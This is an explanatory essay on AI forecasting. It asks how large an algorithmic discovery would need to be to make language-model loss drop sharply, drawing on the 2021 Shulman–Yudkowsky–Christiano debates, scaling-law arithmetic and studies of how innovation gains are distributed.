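# Does a sharp drop in language-model loss need a discovery much larger than the Transformer?

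## The question and the measures it needs

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss has fallen for more than a decade as developers bought more computing power, gathered more text and found better methods. AI forecasters disagree about whether a single new method could make loss fall abruptly, and how large a discovery that would take. Two of them stated this disagreement in a few lines of chat in September 2021.

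Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that technologies tend to advance in sudden jumps and that AI will too. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose opinions carried great weight at the funder Open Philanthropy, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expect progress to stay much closer to past trends. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript published in December 2021, Yudkowsky asked what events would make Shulman think "oh no I'm in the Eliezerverse", the world as Yudkowsky pictures it. Shulman answered "huge kinks in loss graphs on automated programming/Putnam problems". (The Putnam is a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates.) He added that the kinks must not come from "scaling up inputs" and must be caused by "a local discovery that is much bigger in impact" than the Transformer, the network design behind today's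 language models.

Yudkowsky doubted that one needs "something very much bigger than Transformers to get sharp loss drops". Shulman replied that this claim "seems bogus on our respective reads of the data on software advances", where "our" probably means his own and Christiano's. Yudkowsky then accepted sharp drops as evidence for his view, with reservations. He thought they were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but his view did not require them, and he declined to predict any for the next three years in particular. He added that they become more probable as the most dangerous AI comes closer. A few years without sharp drops after 2021 therefore count only weakly against his view.

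The exchange mixes several questions. One is how small a discovery could be and still make loss drop sharply. Yudkowsky's sentence, taken literally, is only about size, and he was right if the Transformer itself caused a sharp drop. Another question is how often such discoveries happen. Someone could accept that a discovery of the Transformer's size is enough and still think that one comes along every ten or twenty years, which would make sharp drops a poor basis for planning. Shulman's appeal to the data on software advances fits a claim about frequency at least as well as a claim about size. The next morning Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, said she was not sure there was any disagreement if Yudkowsky would count Transformers as the kind of innovation he expected, since past trends in software already include them.

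Neither man defined "sharp", but Shulman had given a hint earlier that evening when he described progress in software, including "loss on defined benchmarks", as "not drastically jumpy (like 10 year gains in 1)". To see how demanding that standard is, we need to convert the size of a discovery into a fall in loss and into years of ordinary progress.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it puts a probability on every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it put on the token that really came next. Averaging over many positions gives the cross-entropy loss, which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define in the standard way:

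loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(true next token)

Researchers compute it on held-out text, which the model never saw in training.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, and their average, 1.15, is the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 3.16, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens. If a better model doubles the third probability to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to 0.98 and the perplexity to 2.66.

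Either number can be calculated from the other, so it makes no difference which one a developer publishes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the two as equivalent. The "log-perplexity" in OpenAI's figures is another name for the loss. Pachocki also treats predicting text and compressing it as the same task. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a token of probability p, so the four tokens above would take 6.6 bits under the first model and 5.6 under the better one.

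A model's loss depends on the text it is measured on. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports results for Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, in bits per byte, a form of loss that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. Its loss was 0.34 bits per byte on program code from GitHub, 0.71 on one collection of books and 1.11 on a set of mathematics questions. A graph of loss on code could therefore bend while a graph for books stayed straight, and Shulman's sign was specifically about programming and hard mathematics.

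The loss that developers track also measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards and teaches a model to solve science problems or write code.

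### LSTMs and Transformers

The LSTM (long short-term memory), published by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997, led language modelling until the Transformer. It is a recurrent network. It processes text one token at a time, and its only record of earlier tokens is a fixed-size list of numbers called its state. At each token, learned "gates" with values between 0 and 1 set how much of the old state to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on as output. When the gate that controls how much to keep is near 1, information can last for many steps, which was difficult to achieve with earlier recurrent networks. The design has two drawbacks. The state has to hold everything the network will need from a long passage, however long the passage is. Training also leaves chips built to do thousands of calculations at once partly idle, because the calculation for the 500th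 token cannot start until the 499th is done.

The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017, does away with the running state. It computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a token's query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. This operation, called attention, lets a token draw directly on another hundreds of places back, so the information doesn't degrade by passing through the steps in between. A Transformer stacks many layers of attention, with ordinary neural-network layers between them. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a layer can process all positions at once, which suits modern chips far better than the LSTM's sequence of steps. However, the number of comparisons grows with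 the square of the text's length.

### Scaling laws and reducible loss

For a given method, loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, compute being the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A scaling law is a fitted formula for this regularity. Its simplest form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−g)

where C is compute and A is a constant. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. The remainder, A·C^(−g), is the reducible loss. The scaling exponent g says how fast it shrinks.

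Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 Transformers and fitted a version with two inputs, the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

They found E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Compute, C, is roughly 6·N·D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a larger model against more text. Loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms in the formula then shrink as C^(−g), where g = αβ/(α+β) ≈ 0.154.

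That exponent is not reliable to three decimal places. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding in the printed values added to the error. Their corrected fit has E = 1.82 and exponents that give g = 0.178. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained much smaller Transformers on different data with a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. They used E = 1.9 and found g = 0.093.

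### From gains to loss

Researchers measure the size of a new method's improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to reach the same loss. If the gain is G, the new method at compute C reaches the loss the old method would reach at G·C. The irreducible loss is unchanged, and the reducible loss is multiplied by G^(−g), where g is the old method's scaling exponent.

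The table shows how much each of three gains cuts reducible loss under the three Transformer exponents above. The last two columns express the same gains as years of growth in training compute, at two growth rates.

| Gain | Cut at g = 0.093 | Cut at g = 0.154 | Cut at g = 0.178 | Years at 4.1x a year | Years at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12% | 19% | 22% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10x | 19% | 30% | 34% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
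| 100x | 35% | 51% | 56% | 3.3 | 2.9 |

These are cuts in reducible loss, and the same cuts are much smaller as a share of total loss. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, should have a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. A discovery worth ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.86. Under the corrected fit of Besiroglu and colleagues, the same discovery would lower it from 1.97 to 1.92. That drop is smaller despite the steeper exponent, because their higher estimate of the irreducible loss, E, leaves less to reduce. Total loss would therefore fall by 3 or 4 per cent. People who agree on the facts could easily disagree about whether that is sharp, depending on whether they look at total or reducible loss.

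The gain needed for a given drop in loss depends heavily on the exponent. Halving reducible loss takes a gain of about 50x at g = 0.178, about 90x at 0.154 and about 1,700x at 0.093. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts loss less accurately as the compute gap widens between the models used to fit it and the models whose loss is being predicted, so the figures for 100x are less reliable than those for 4x.

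So far G has been a single number, which is correct only if the old and new methods have the same exponent. They then appear as parallel lines on a chart with logarithmic scales, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the gain. If the new method's line is steeper, the distance widens as compute grows, and the gain is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. They put the LSTM's exponent at 0.067 and the Transformer's at 0.093, so f(C) grows as C^0.28 and the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Any claim that the Transformer was "worth" some multiple of compute is incomplete unless it specifies the compute at which the two are compared. The LSTM's lower exponent also changes the conversion from gain to loss, so a tenfold gain takes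 only 14 per cent off the reducible loss.

### From gains to years

Developers get lower losses even without new methods, because they keep buying more compute. Another measure of a discovery's size is therefore the time that compute growth would take to lower loss by the same amount. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1x a year for the training compute of notable models. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020 and 4.4x for AI models of all kinds since 2010. At any of these rates, a 4x gain is worth about a year of compute growth, a 10x gain about a year and a half, and a 100x gain about three years.

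Shulman's phrase about ten years' gains in one referred to software progress. Gundlach and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss by 2.8x a year between 2012 and 2023, and their own reconstruction gives 2.1x. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 33,000x and 1,700x. A discovery that cut compute by 100x would deliver four and a half to six years of software progress at once, which is a large jump but well short of "drastically jumpy" in Shulman's sense. However, he offered the phrase as an illustration, so it would be unfair to treat it as his threshold for a sharp drop, and Yudkowsky gave no threshold.

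### What "sharp drop" can mean

Loss can fall suddenly during a single training run, when a slowly improving network learns some new regularity in a short time. Hoogland and colleagues study a related phenomenon, abrupt changes in the internal structure of a small Transformer as it trains. Shulman and Yudkowsky were instead arguing about how much difference a new method makes between one finished model and the next.

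That difference shows most cleanly as a lower loss at equal compute. For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. Chinchilla's loss on GitHub code was 0.337 bits per byte, compared with 0.377 for Gopher, an improvement of 11 per cent. On the mathematics questions the improvement was 3 per cent. This comparison does not involve dates, so the compute-equivalent gain is the natural measure for it.

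A trend break, by contrast, is a change in how fast the best loss falls over calendar time. Whether a discovery stands out from everything else that affects the loss depends as much on how fast it is adopted as on how large it is. If compute grows 5x a year and g is 0.154, reducible loss falls by about 22 per cent a year with no new ideas. A 4x gain that reached the best models all at once would raise that to 37 per cent for one year, after which the old rate would return. The same gain spread evenly over four years would raise the annual fall to 26 per cent, and too few models appear each year for anyone to be confident of seeing the change.

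The shape of the break also shows whether the gain depends on scale. A gain that is the same at every scale produces a step, after which the line continues at its old slope. A scale-dependent gain bends the line and leaves it steeper as long as compute keeps growing. A newsletter from Epoch AI describes these as a parallel shift and a change of slope. Strictly, only the bend is a kink. Shulman said "kinks" and Yudkowsky said "drops", but nothing in the conversation suggests that either intended a distinction.

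A trend can also break without a discovery, for instance because developers suddenly spend more. The clearest recent break is in OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to these figures and find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The test text comes from OpenAI's codebase, so this is a kink in a loss graph on something close to automated programming, the subject Shulman had named in a chat with Yudkowsky and Cotra. Whether it is the kink he described depends on his other conditions. A plot of loss against release date cannot separate the effect of a new method from that of larger inputs without an estimate of what the old method would have achieved with the same compute.

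## The view that a discovery of the Transformer's size is enough

Over the next few days of September 2021, mostly in argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky explained why he expects more discoveries as large as the Transformer. He thinks many more ideas like ReLUs, batch normalization and Transformers remain to be found. A ReLU is a function inside a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, and batch normalization rescales the numbers passing between layers to keep them in a workable range. Each takes a few lines of code, yet both made deep networks much easier to train. Yudkowsky was less sure that researchers would look for such ideas, since they may prefer work with "a nice predictable payoff". When Christiano asked whether big wins should keep coming even as a field matures, Yudkowsky said only that his own view allows this much more readily than Christiano's does.

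He compared such discoveries to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not, yet needed no miraculous new material. A new AI method could likewise do what its predecessors could not while consisting mostly of familiar parts. This is a fair point about how novel a discovery has to be, but Shulman had asked for one with a much bigger impact than the Transformer. Cotra objected that the first flight did nothing to lower the cost of travel, which many people were trying to do. It was a leap only on measures such as height flown, which almost nobody was trying to improve. Many people work to lower the loss of language models, so on her argument loss should behave more like the cost of travel.

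### Techniques that saturate

Yudkowsky expects trends to break mainly because techniques saturate. A method improves with more training, the returns shrink, and eventually someone has to find a new method before further training helps much. One of his examples in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* was processor clock speed, which impressed everyone around 2000 by rising every year but later stopped rising. He said people could still draw a smooth graph of computing progress, but only by changing what it measured.

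He therefore expects the trend for any one technology to break down often. A trend across several technologies should occasionally break upwards, when a new algorithm "on the level of Transformers" comes out.

Saturation alone does not make loss drop sharply, though. If a successor appears just as the old method's loss flattens, the best loss in the field keeps falling at about its usual rate. The drop is sharp only if the successor is late or is much better from the start. Shulman also did not think that trends last forever. Scaling laws had held while compute grew by eight or nine factors of ten, which made him confident that they would hold for the next couple of factors of ten, but not for ten more.

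Saturation also affects which comparisons should be surprising. Yudkowsky said he would be more impressed by a new method that used a tenth of an old model's compute and still beat it than by one that the old method could not match even with ten times the compute. If old methods saturate, the second result should be expected. Christiano agreed that the first is much harder to achieve.

### How much Yudkowsky was predicting

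Christiano forecast that gains as big as the Transformer's would become rarer, but Yudkowsky replied that he expects more of them. Yudkowsky also thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four, beyond stacking extra layers on existing models.

Yudkowsky's example of a big insight was the discovery of how to train deep networks without the signals inside them growing out of control or dying away, not the Transformer. Christiano called that discovery an accumulation of small insights, including ReLUs, batch normalization and residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer. Yudkowsky declined to say whether the Transformer was a big insight. He also conceded that the inventions that made deep networks work did not immediately give their inventors huge jumps in capability,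 with the Transformer as a possible exception.

This concession weakens his case from history. If big insights usually need years of smaller additions before they produce results, the Transformer is the only evidence left that a discovery can make loss drop sharply. The concession also doesn't settle what he expected before AGI. Cotra's impression was that he expected one or a few innovations with a much larger impact than the Transformer. He could expect that and still believe that a smaller discovery is enough for a sharp drop in loss.

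He hedged the forecast in other ways besides declining to predict kinks within three years. He trusts a trend more when people can benchmark it, at least for the next data point, partly because developers optimise for whatever they measure. Loss is about as easy to benchmark as anything in AI. He said he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-4, then unreleased, matched the trends on benchmarks but did not seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Cotra suggested a bet on how many of a basket of performance trends would break upwards within two or three years. He was pessimistic about settling the terms, because he and Christiano would consult the same past data and might disagree about what counts as a break.

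Yudkowsky also allowed that a big win might be only slightly better than the old method when first demonstrated, and four or ten times as efficient a couple of years later, once other people had added what it needed. In that case the loss graph might show no sharp drop.

### Gwern's argument about unused compute

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI scaling closely, made the saturation argument concrete after the conversation appeared in December 2021. Christiano had said that he would not count the step from LSTMs to Transformers as a point for Yudkowsky, because the effect was not big enough. He would be surprised by an idea that turned an algorithm that did not scale into one that did. Gwern answered that the Transformer was such an idea.

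Hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and Gwern thought this was because larger ones gained too little from the extra compute. Transformers kept improving far past that size. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. He also argued that the two families differ too much for "a tweak or two" to turn one into the other, so people refining LSTMs would not have gradually arrived at the better design. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the longer the better family goes undiscovered, the more compute is available to train it when someone finds it. AI researchers call this unused computing power an overhang.

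Gwern was also confident that without the Transformer, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3 and seen it fail, and the field would have kept using small LSTMs. He thought the other giant models of 2020 and 2021, from Google and from Chinese and Korean companies, would not have existed either. His evidence was that no one had produced a recurrent network that kept scaling.

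Christiano replied that nobody can observe such a world "by simply looking", since it depends on what other research people would have done and how well it would have gone. By 2017 researchers were already widely using attention with LSTMs, and in the September conversation Christiano had summed up the Transformer's history as "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention". He asked whether attention never caught on in Gwern's world, or whether everyone used it without thinking of self-attention. Christiano said he might accept Gwern's conclusions for some of these worlds and still find the worlds too implausible to be interesting.

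Christiano has the stronger argument here. The lack of large recurrent networks after 2017 is weak evidence, because researchers who had the Transformer had little reason to keep improving the LSTM. Christiano had also said that a method developed at one scale generally does badly far beyond it unless people keep adjusting it. Yudkowsky's comparison is uneven, because he imagined scaling up the best earlier methods with no later improvements, but included the minimum of later innovations that the Transformer needed to scale at all.

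However, the reply does not dispute that Transformers made better use of large amounts of compute than the LSTMs people actually had. It mainly implies a shorter likely delay before someone replaced the LSTM. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the two families indicate that if developers had kept enlarging their LSTMs at 4.1x a year, each year without the Transformer would have multiplied its eventual saving in compute by about 1.5, and five years by about seven. If someone was bound to drop the LSTM within a year or two, the saving would have grown little.

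### Where the unused compute sits

Part of Gwern's argument is arithmetic, since a gain that grows with scale is larger when it arrives late. Whether loss then drops sharply, and what kind of drop it is, depends on what developers did with their money before the gain arrived.

In Gwern's story, developers stop scaling up LSTMs because larger ones disappoint. Training runs stay small, and the unused compute consists of chips that other industries own or that no one has ordered yet. The new method first appears in a small run, where its advantage is modest, and loss then falls as fast as developers can raise money and buy chips, which can be fast. Going from a $100,000 run to a $10 million run buys about 100 times the compute, enough to cut a Transformer's reducible loss by a third or more. On a plot of loss against date, this would look like a sudden drop. But most of the drop would come from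 larger inputs, which Shulman had explicitly excluded, so the same event could fit Yudkowsky's phrase about sharp loss drops but fail Shulman's test.

Christiano also considered a modest improvement followed by a very rapid scale-up, which he said amounts to a bet about computing budgets. He expected most of the feasible scale-up to be over by the time AI comes close to transforming the world. He had pointed out that spending 100 times more is easy when it means $1 million, but that developers will do it only for the most important tasks when it means $10 billion.

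The other possibility is that developers keep spending on the old method after it has become a poor use of money. Christiano agreed that there would be a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt arrival of extremely powerful AI, if people were doing AGI research with 10^30 operations, using methods that flounder at 10^25, and a new method then brought a speedup of more than ten times. He denied that the Transformer was an example of this.

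If an old method had the LSTM's exponent of 0.067, a new one had the Transformer's 0.093, and the two performed equally well at 10^25 operations, then at 10^30 the new method's reducible loss would be 26 per cent lower. The new method could match the old one's result at 10^30 with 25 times less compute, while the old method would need almost 90 times more to match the new one. The gap between those two numbers is the asymmetry that Yudkowsky noticed. A difference in exponents no larger than the one between LSTMs and Transformers could therefore meet Christiano's condition, which supports Yudkowsky on the size of discovery needed.

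This view's demanding assumption is that nobody finds the better method during the seven or eight years that compute would take, at recent growth rates, to rise from 10^25 to 10^30. A large gain at equal compute is more likely to build up if the old method still repays investment during that time, but less well than the undiscovered one would. If the old method stopped improving at 10^25, developers would be unlikely to pay for runs 100,000 times larger, although they might own the chips for another purpose, such as serving customers. Christiano thought progress in a field generally becomes smoother as the field grows, but he granted that the upside from innovations that improve scaling becomes larger.

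### Neglected corners

Yudkowsky attributes a long wait for a discovery to neglect. In November 2021, he and Christiano argued over a possible example of such neglect, involving EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Gwern guessed that a version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed about four times as many frames. One of the main changes in EfficientZero was to train its prediction of the game's next state against the state that actually followed. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes was puzzled that DeepMind had not already done this, because people had discussed the idea in about 2018.

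At first Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano answered that few people were competing on this benchmark, that MuZero had not held the record on it, and that a fourfold gain was not startling in an area already improving two to four times a year. Yudkowsky replied that the research leading to AGI might also come from an area where few people had worked hard since a prototype two years earlier. Christiano accepted that his view depends on this not happening. He expects anything close to transformative AI to have more work behind it than language modelling had in 2021.

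This makes neglect a better argument about AGI than about loss. EfficientZero shows that a fairly obvious idea can go unused for about three years in a small field. But many well-paid people are looking for ways to lower the loss of leading language models, and they would all have to overlook such an idea for it to stay unused.

### Ruthenis and Altman

The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis defended a related view in 2025. He expected the returns from current language models to diminish and a later innovation to change everything. That innovation might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" or something entirely different. Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR took the forecast to mean that a single architectural innovation in the 2030s would lead to an AI takeover within a year.

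Ruthenis argued that people search for technologies in discrete steps, while evolution and training can change a genome or a network's parameters gradually because the versions in between also work. He claimed that inventors have no such continuous path. For example, they did not reach the aeroplane by improving carriages, and he thought the move from simple, fully connected networks to Transformers was a similar jump. After objections, he withdrew the claim that no continuous path exists, but kept the narrower claim that the best technology for a job often descends from something other than the previous best, as the car did not descend from the horse. He expects AGI to come from a line of research that is currently out of favour.

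Even if Ruthenis is right about designs, performance need not jump, and he treats that as a separate question. Kwa agreed with him that technologies often give way to others with a different ancestry, but thought that performance usually stays continuous when they do. Ruthenis suggested this may be because a new approach starts out promising in theory but poor in practice. Its supporters tinker with prototypes, and it takes over as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. In that case, even a radical discovery would cause no sudden drop in the lowest loss achieved, though loss might fall faster afterwards.

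Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford, that he would bet there is "another new architecture to find" that will be as big a gain as Transformers were over LSTMs. He was answering a question about which area of AI is now promising and underrated, as OpenAI was in 2016. He added that AI models are finally smart enough to help find the architecture. He did not name a candidate or say how he would measure the gain.

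Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* as an admission that larger models will not reach AGI. He reads too much into it. At the same event, Altman told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). Later that year, again at Stanford, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He evidently thinks that a discovery as large as the Transformer can be found and that progress can continue before anyone finds it.

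Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google in June 2026 to lead OpenAI's architecture research. The article also cites Google DeepMind research that found pure feed-forward Transformers bad at maintaining a changing internal state, a weakness that a successor might fix. The Transformer gave up the running state that the LSTM had. Shazeer's appointment shows that OpenAI takes the possibility of a successor seriously, though it isn't evidence that one exists. It also makes a long neglect of architecture research less likely, and without such neglect a large hidden gain has less time to build up.

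## The view that it would take something far larger

Shulman and Christiano accept that AI research sometimes produces large gains, but they doubt that these make up much of total progress. Christiano also expects the gains to shrink as more people look for them. On this view, another discovery the size of the Transformer would amount to a good year of progress for the field, and only a far larger one would make loss drop sharply.

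Shulman gave his main reason when Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what steady growth in the sizes of ships and bridges could show about an algorithm that nobody had found yet. Shulman replied that it shows that the ideas people have already explored are not so "concentrated and lumpy" that the law of large numbers stops being a good first approximation when thousands or millions of people contribute. He said that this "specifically includes past computer science innovation". In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, where he relied partly on data about sudden advances collected by the research group AI Impacts, he added that software progress is smoother still on the measures that bigger markets use.

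Nobody in these conversations set the argument out in full. With Christiano's and Cotra's remarks added to Shulman's, it runs roughly like this:

1. Loss falls through many separate improvements, and a single one rarely outweighs the rest.
2. The more people work on a problem, the less any one new idea adds.
3. The trend in software progress already includes discoveries as large as the Transformer.
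4. Another discovery of that size would therefore leave loss close to its trend, and a sharp drop would need something much larger, of a kind that computer science has hardly ever produced.

### Whether gains average out

Under the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws settles near its expected value as the draws accumulate. Suppose each improvement adds an amount whose standard deviation is v times its mean. The total of n independent improvements then has a standard deviation of v/√n times its mean. With v = 1 and a hundred improvements a year, progress in a typical year would be within about 10 per cent of its expected value.

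Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so their logarithms add. This helps Shulman's argument, because logarithms shrink the differences between large and small ideas. A 10x gain equals about six 1.5x gains combined, and a 100x gain equals about eleven. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the improvements whose benefit does not depend on scale contribute less than 1.5x, while a handful approach or exceed 2x, and these gains are similar enough in size to average out well.

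However, Gundlach and colleagues also concluded that progress is more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with rare changes of architecture interrupting long periods of refinement. The law of large numbers requires many draws, which is not the same as many researchers. If a thousand people all tune the same architecture, their many small gains add up to a predictable total, but they do not average out a change of architecture that comes once in a decade.

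Studies of innovation in general give another reason for doubt. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found in eight sets of data that the top 10 per cent of inventions captured between 48 and 93 per cent of the total returns. They concluded that returns remain substantially variable even across a large portfolio of projects. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, found that profits fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve, better than a Pareto distribution. The difference matters because a log-normal average eventually stabilises as the sample grows, while some Pareto distributions have such extreme values that their average never does.

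The number of projects needed before the total return becomes predictable depends on how skewed the returns are. If returns are log-normal and the top tenth of projects captures 48 per cent of them, the total return on 1,000 independent projects has a standard deviation of about 6 per cent of its mean. If the top tenth captures 93 per cent, the standard deviation is about 140 per cent of the mean, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 200,000 projects. Shulman's argument would therefore work very well at the less skewed end of Scherer and Harhoff's range and fail at the more skewed end.

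These are financial returns, though, and they exaggerate differences in performance because a slightly better product can take most of a market. Gains in compute efficiency could be much less skewed, so the evidence from profits shows only that having many contributors does not guarantee smoothness.

Evidence from computer science is mixed. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found noisy but mostly incremental improvement that was fairly smooth on a scale of years. In those areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. This is close to what Shulman described. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied many more cases and found much less smooth progress. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, a companion to the study, covers 113 families of algorithms and contrasts steady hardware gains with the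 "large, but infrequent improvements" in algorithms. According to MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, the average family has eight algorithms, only a couple of which improved its efficiency. Even so, 43 per cent of families improved at least as fast per year as Moore's law on large problems.

The two results can be reconciled. Sherry and Thompson measured the worst-case running time that an algorithm guarantees, which changes only when someone finds a better algorithm, so progress on a single problem has to come in steps. A measure that depends on many algorithms can improve smoothly even if each of them improves in steps. Language-model loss is somewhere in between. It depends on the optimiser, the data, the tokenizer and much else, but all of these work through one architecture, so a step in the architecture affects them all.

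### Crowded fields

Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect the steps to get smaller. In late September 2021, in discussions with Ngo and colleagues, he described it as a combination of two beliefs. The first is that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he regards as a strong empirical fact about technology. The second, which he holds slightly less firmly, is that larger rewards attract more people. Ideas that take little work but have huge effects should then remain to be found mainly where few people are looking.

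A team that is large compared with all previous efforts in an area can make giant improvements. A small team might make one by luck, but Christiano thinks this becomes increasingly unlikely as the field grows. He gave AlexNet and the Transformer as examples of big wins by small groups. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, started the deep learning boom. Christiano considered the Transformer a much smaller advance than AlexNet and expected later ones to keep getting smaller.

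Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on compute. By "innovation" he meant something that took little work to find compared with the work already put into the problem. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if one of a hundred startups with $10 billion between them spent $100 million and found an idea that was ten times as efficient. Christiano said it would.

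A 4x gain is worth only about a year of compute growth, so Christiano's threshold is much lower than Shulman's. A series of new discoveries as large as the Transformer would be strong evidence against Christiano's view, but it would not be the sign that Shulman asked for. Both men believe that large gains are rare and getting rarer.

Christiano's other test concerned machine translation. He would have been surprised by a 10x gain there in 2021, but he thought it likely enough that its probability was worth discussing. If DeepMind beat Google Brain by that factor the following year, it would be "a significant strike" against him. He also guessed that the team with the bright idea already had less than a 10x advantage over its rivals in translation, and that it would have less than a 2x advantage in tasks important enough to transform the economy.

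Yudkowsky tried the translation test on an imaginary case in which DeepMind releases a superb translator in 2023, and its own graph shows the system matching earlier methods with 12 times less training compute. A critic objects that the earlier methods are a year old and that the new system also benefits from an unrelated training trick. Christiano agreed that real cases would probably be hard to evaluate. He expected to fall back on a rougher comparison, measuring how much better a model gets when it is ten times bigger and using that to judge how far the winner is ahead of its competitors. This is fairly easy for loss, because a scaling law gives the conversion, but not for translation quality. A reader of the Shulman and Yudkowsky transcript proposed DeepL, a small company whose translator the reader thought better than Google's, as proof that a good algorithm can beat far greater resources.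 The reader then looked up published comparisons of the two, which gave conflicting results.

The Transformer is a difficult case for Christiano's view. He first guessed that it would not pass his 4x test, then looked at the translation results in the original paper and read them as a gain of 10x to 100x, a figure that others dispute. He conceded that giant gains in that paper are evidence against his view. He said much the same about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, but thought that there were many other data points and that most favoured him. He also believed that even in 2021 companies did not take machine translation very seriously. If so, a field can employ many researchers at one of the world's richest companies and still not be crowded enough for his argument to apply, and he gave no figure for how crowded it must be.

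It is also unclear what counts as a field. Few people were building powered aeroplanes in 1903, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships are included. After any surprise, someone can define the field so narrowly that only the winner was working in it. Christiano's answer was to look at the task instead. He would be surprised if a neglected technology suddenly overtook the best method on a task people already care a lot about. New technologies usually start out worse than old ones, and in important areas they attract serious investment well before they catch up. People clearly care a lot about language-model loss, so the problem of defining the field matters less here than elsewhere. Christiano did allow one exception. A private project might put 20 person-years into a method before announcing it, and outsiders would then see a sudden jump where insiders had seen gradual progress.

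A harder problem is that the causation could run the other way. When a subject offers many small, valuable improvements, companies can hire ordinary researchers to find them, and the subject becomes crowded. The crowding is then good evidence about the progress available now, but it does little to show that no large gain remains.

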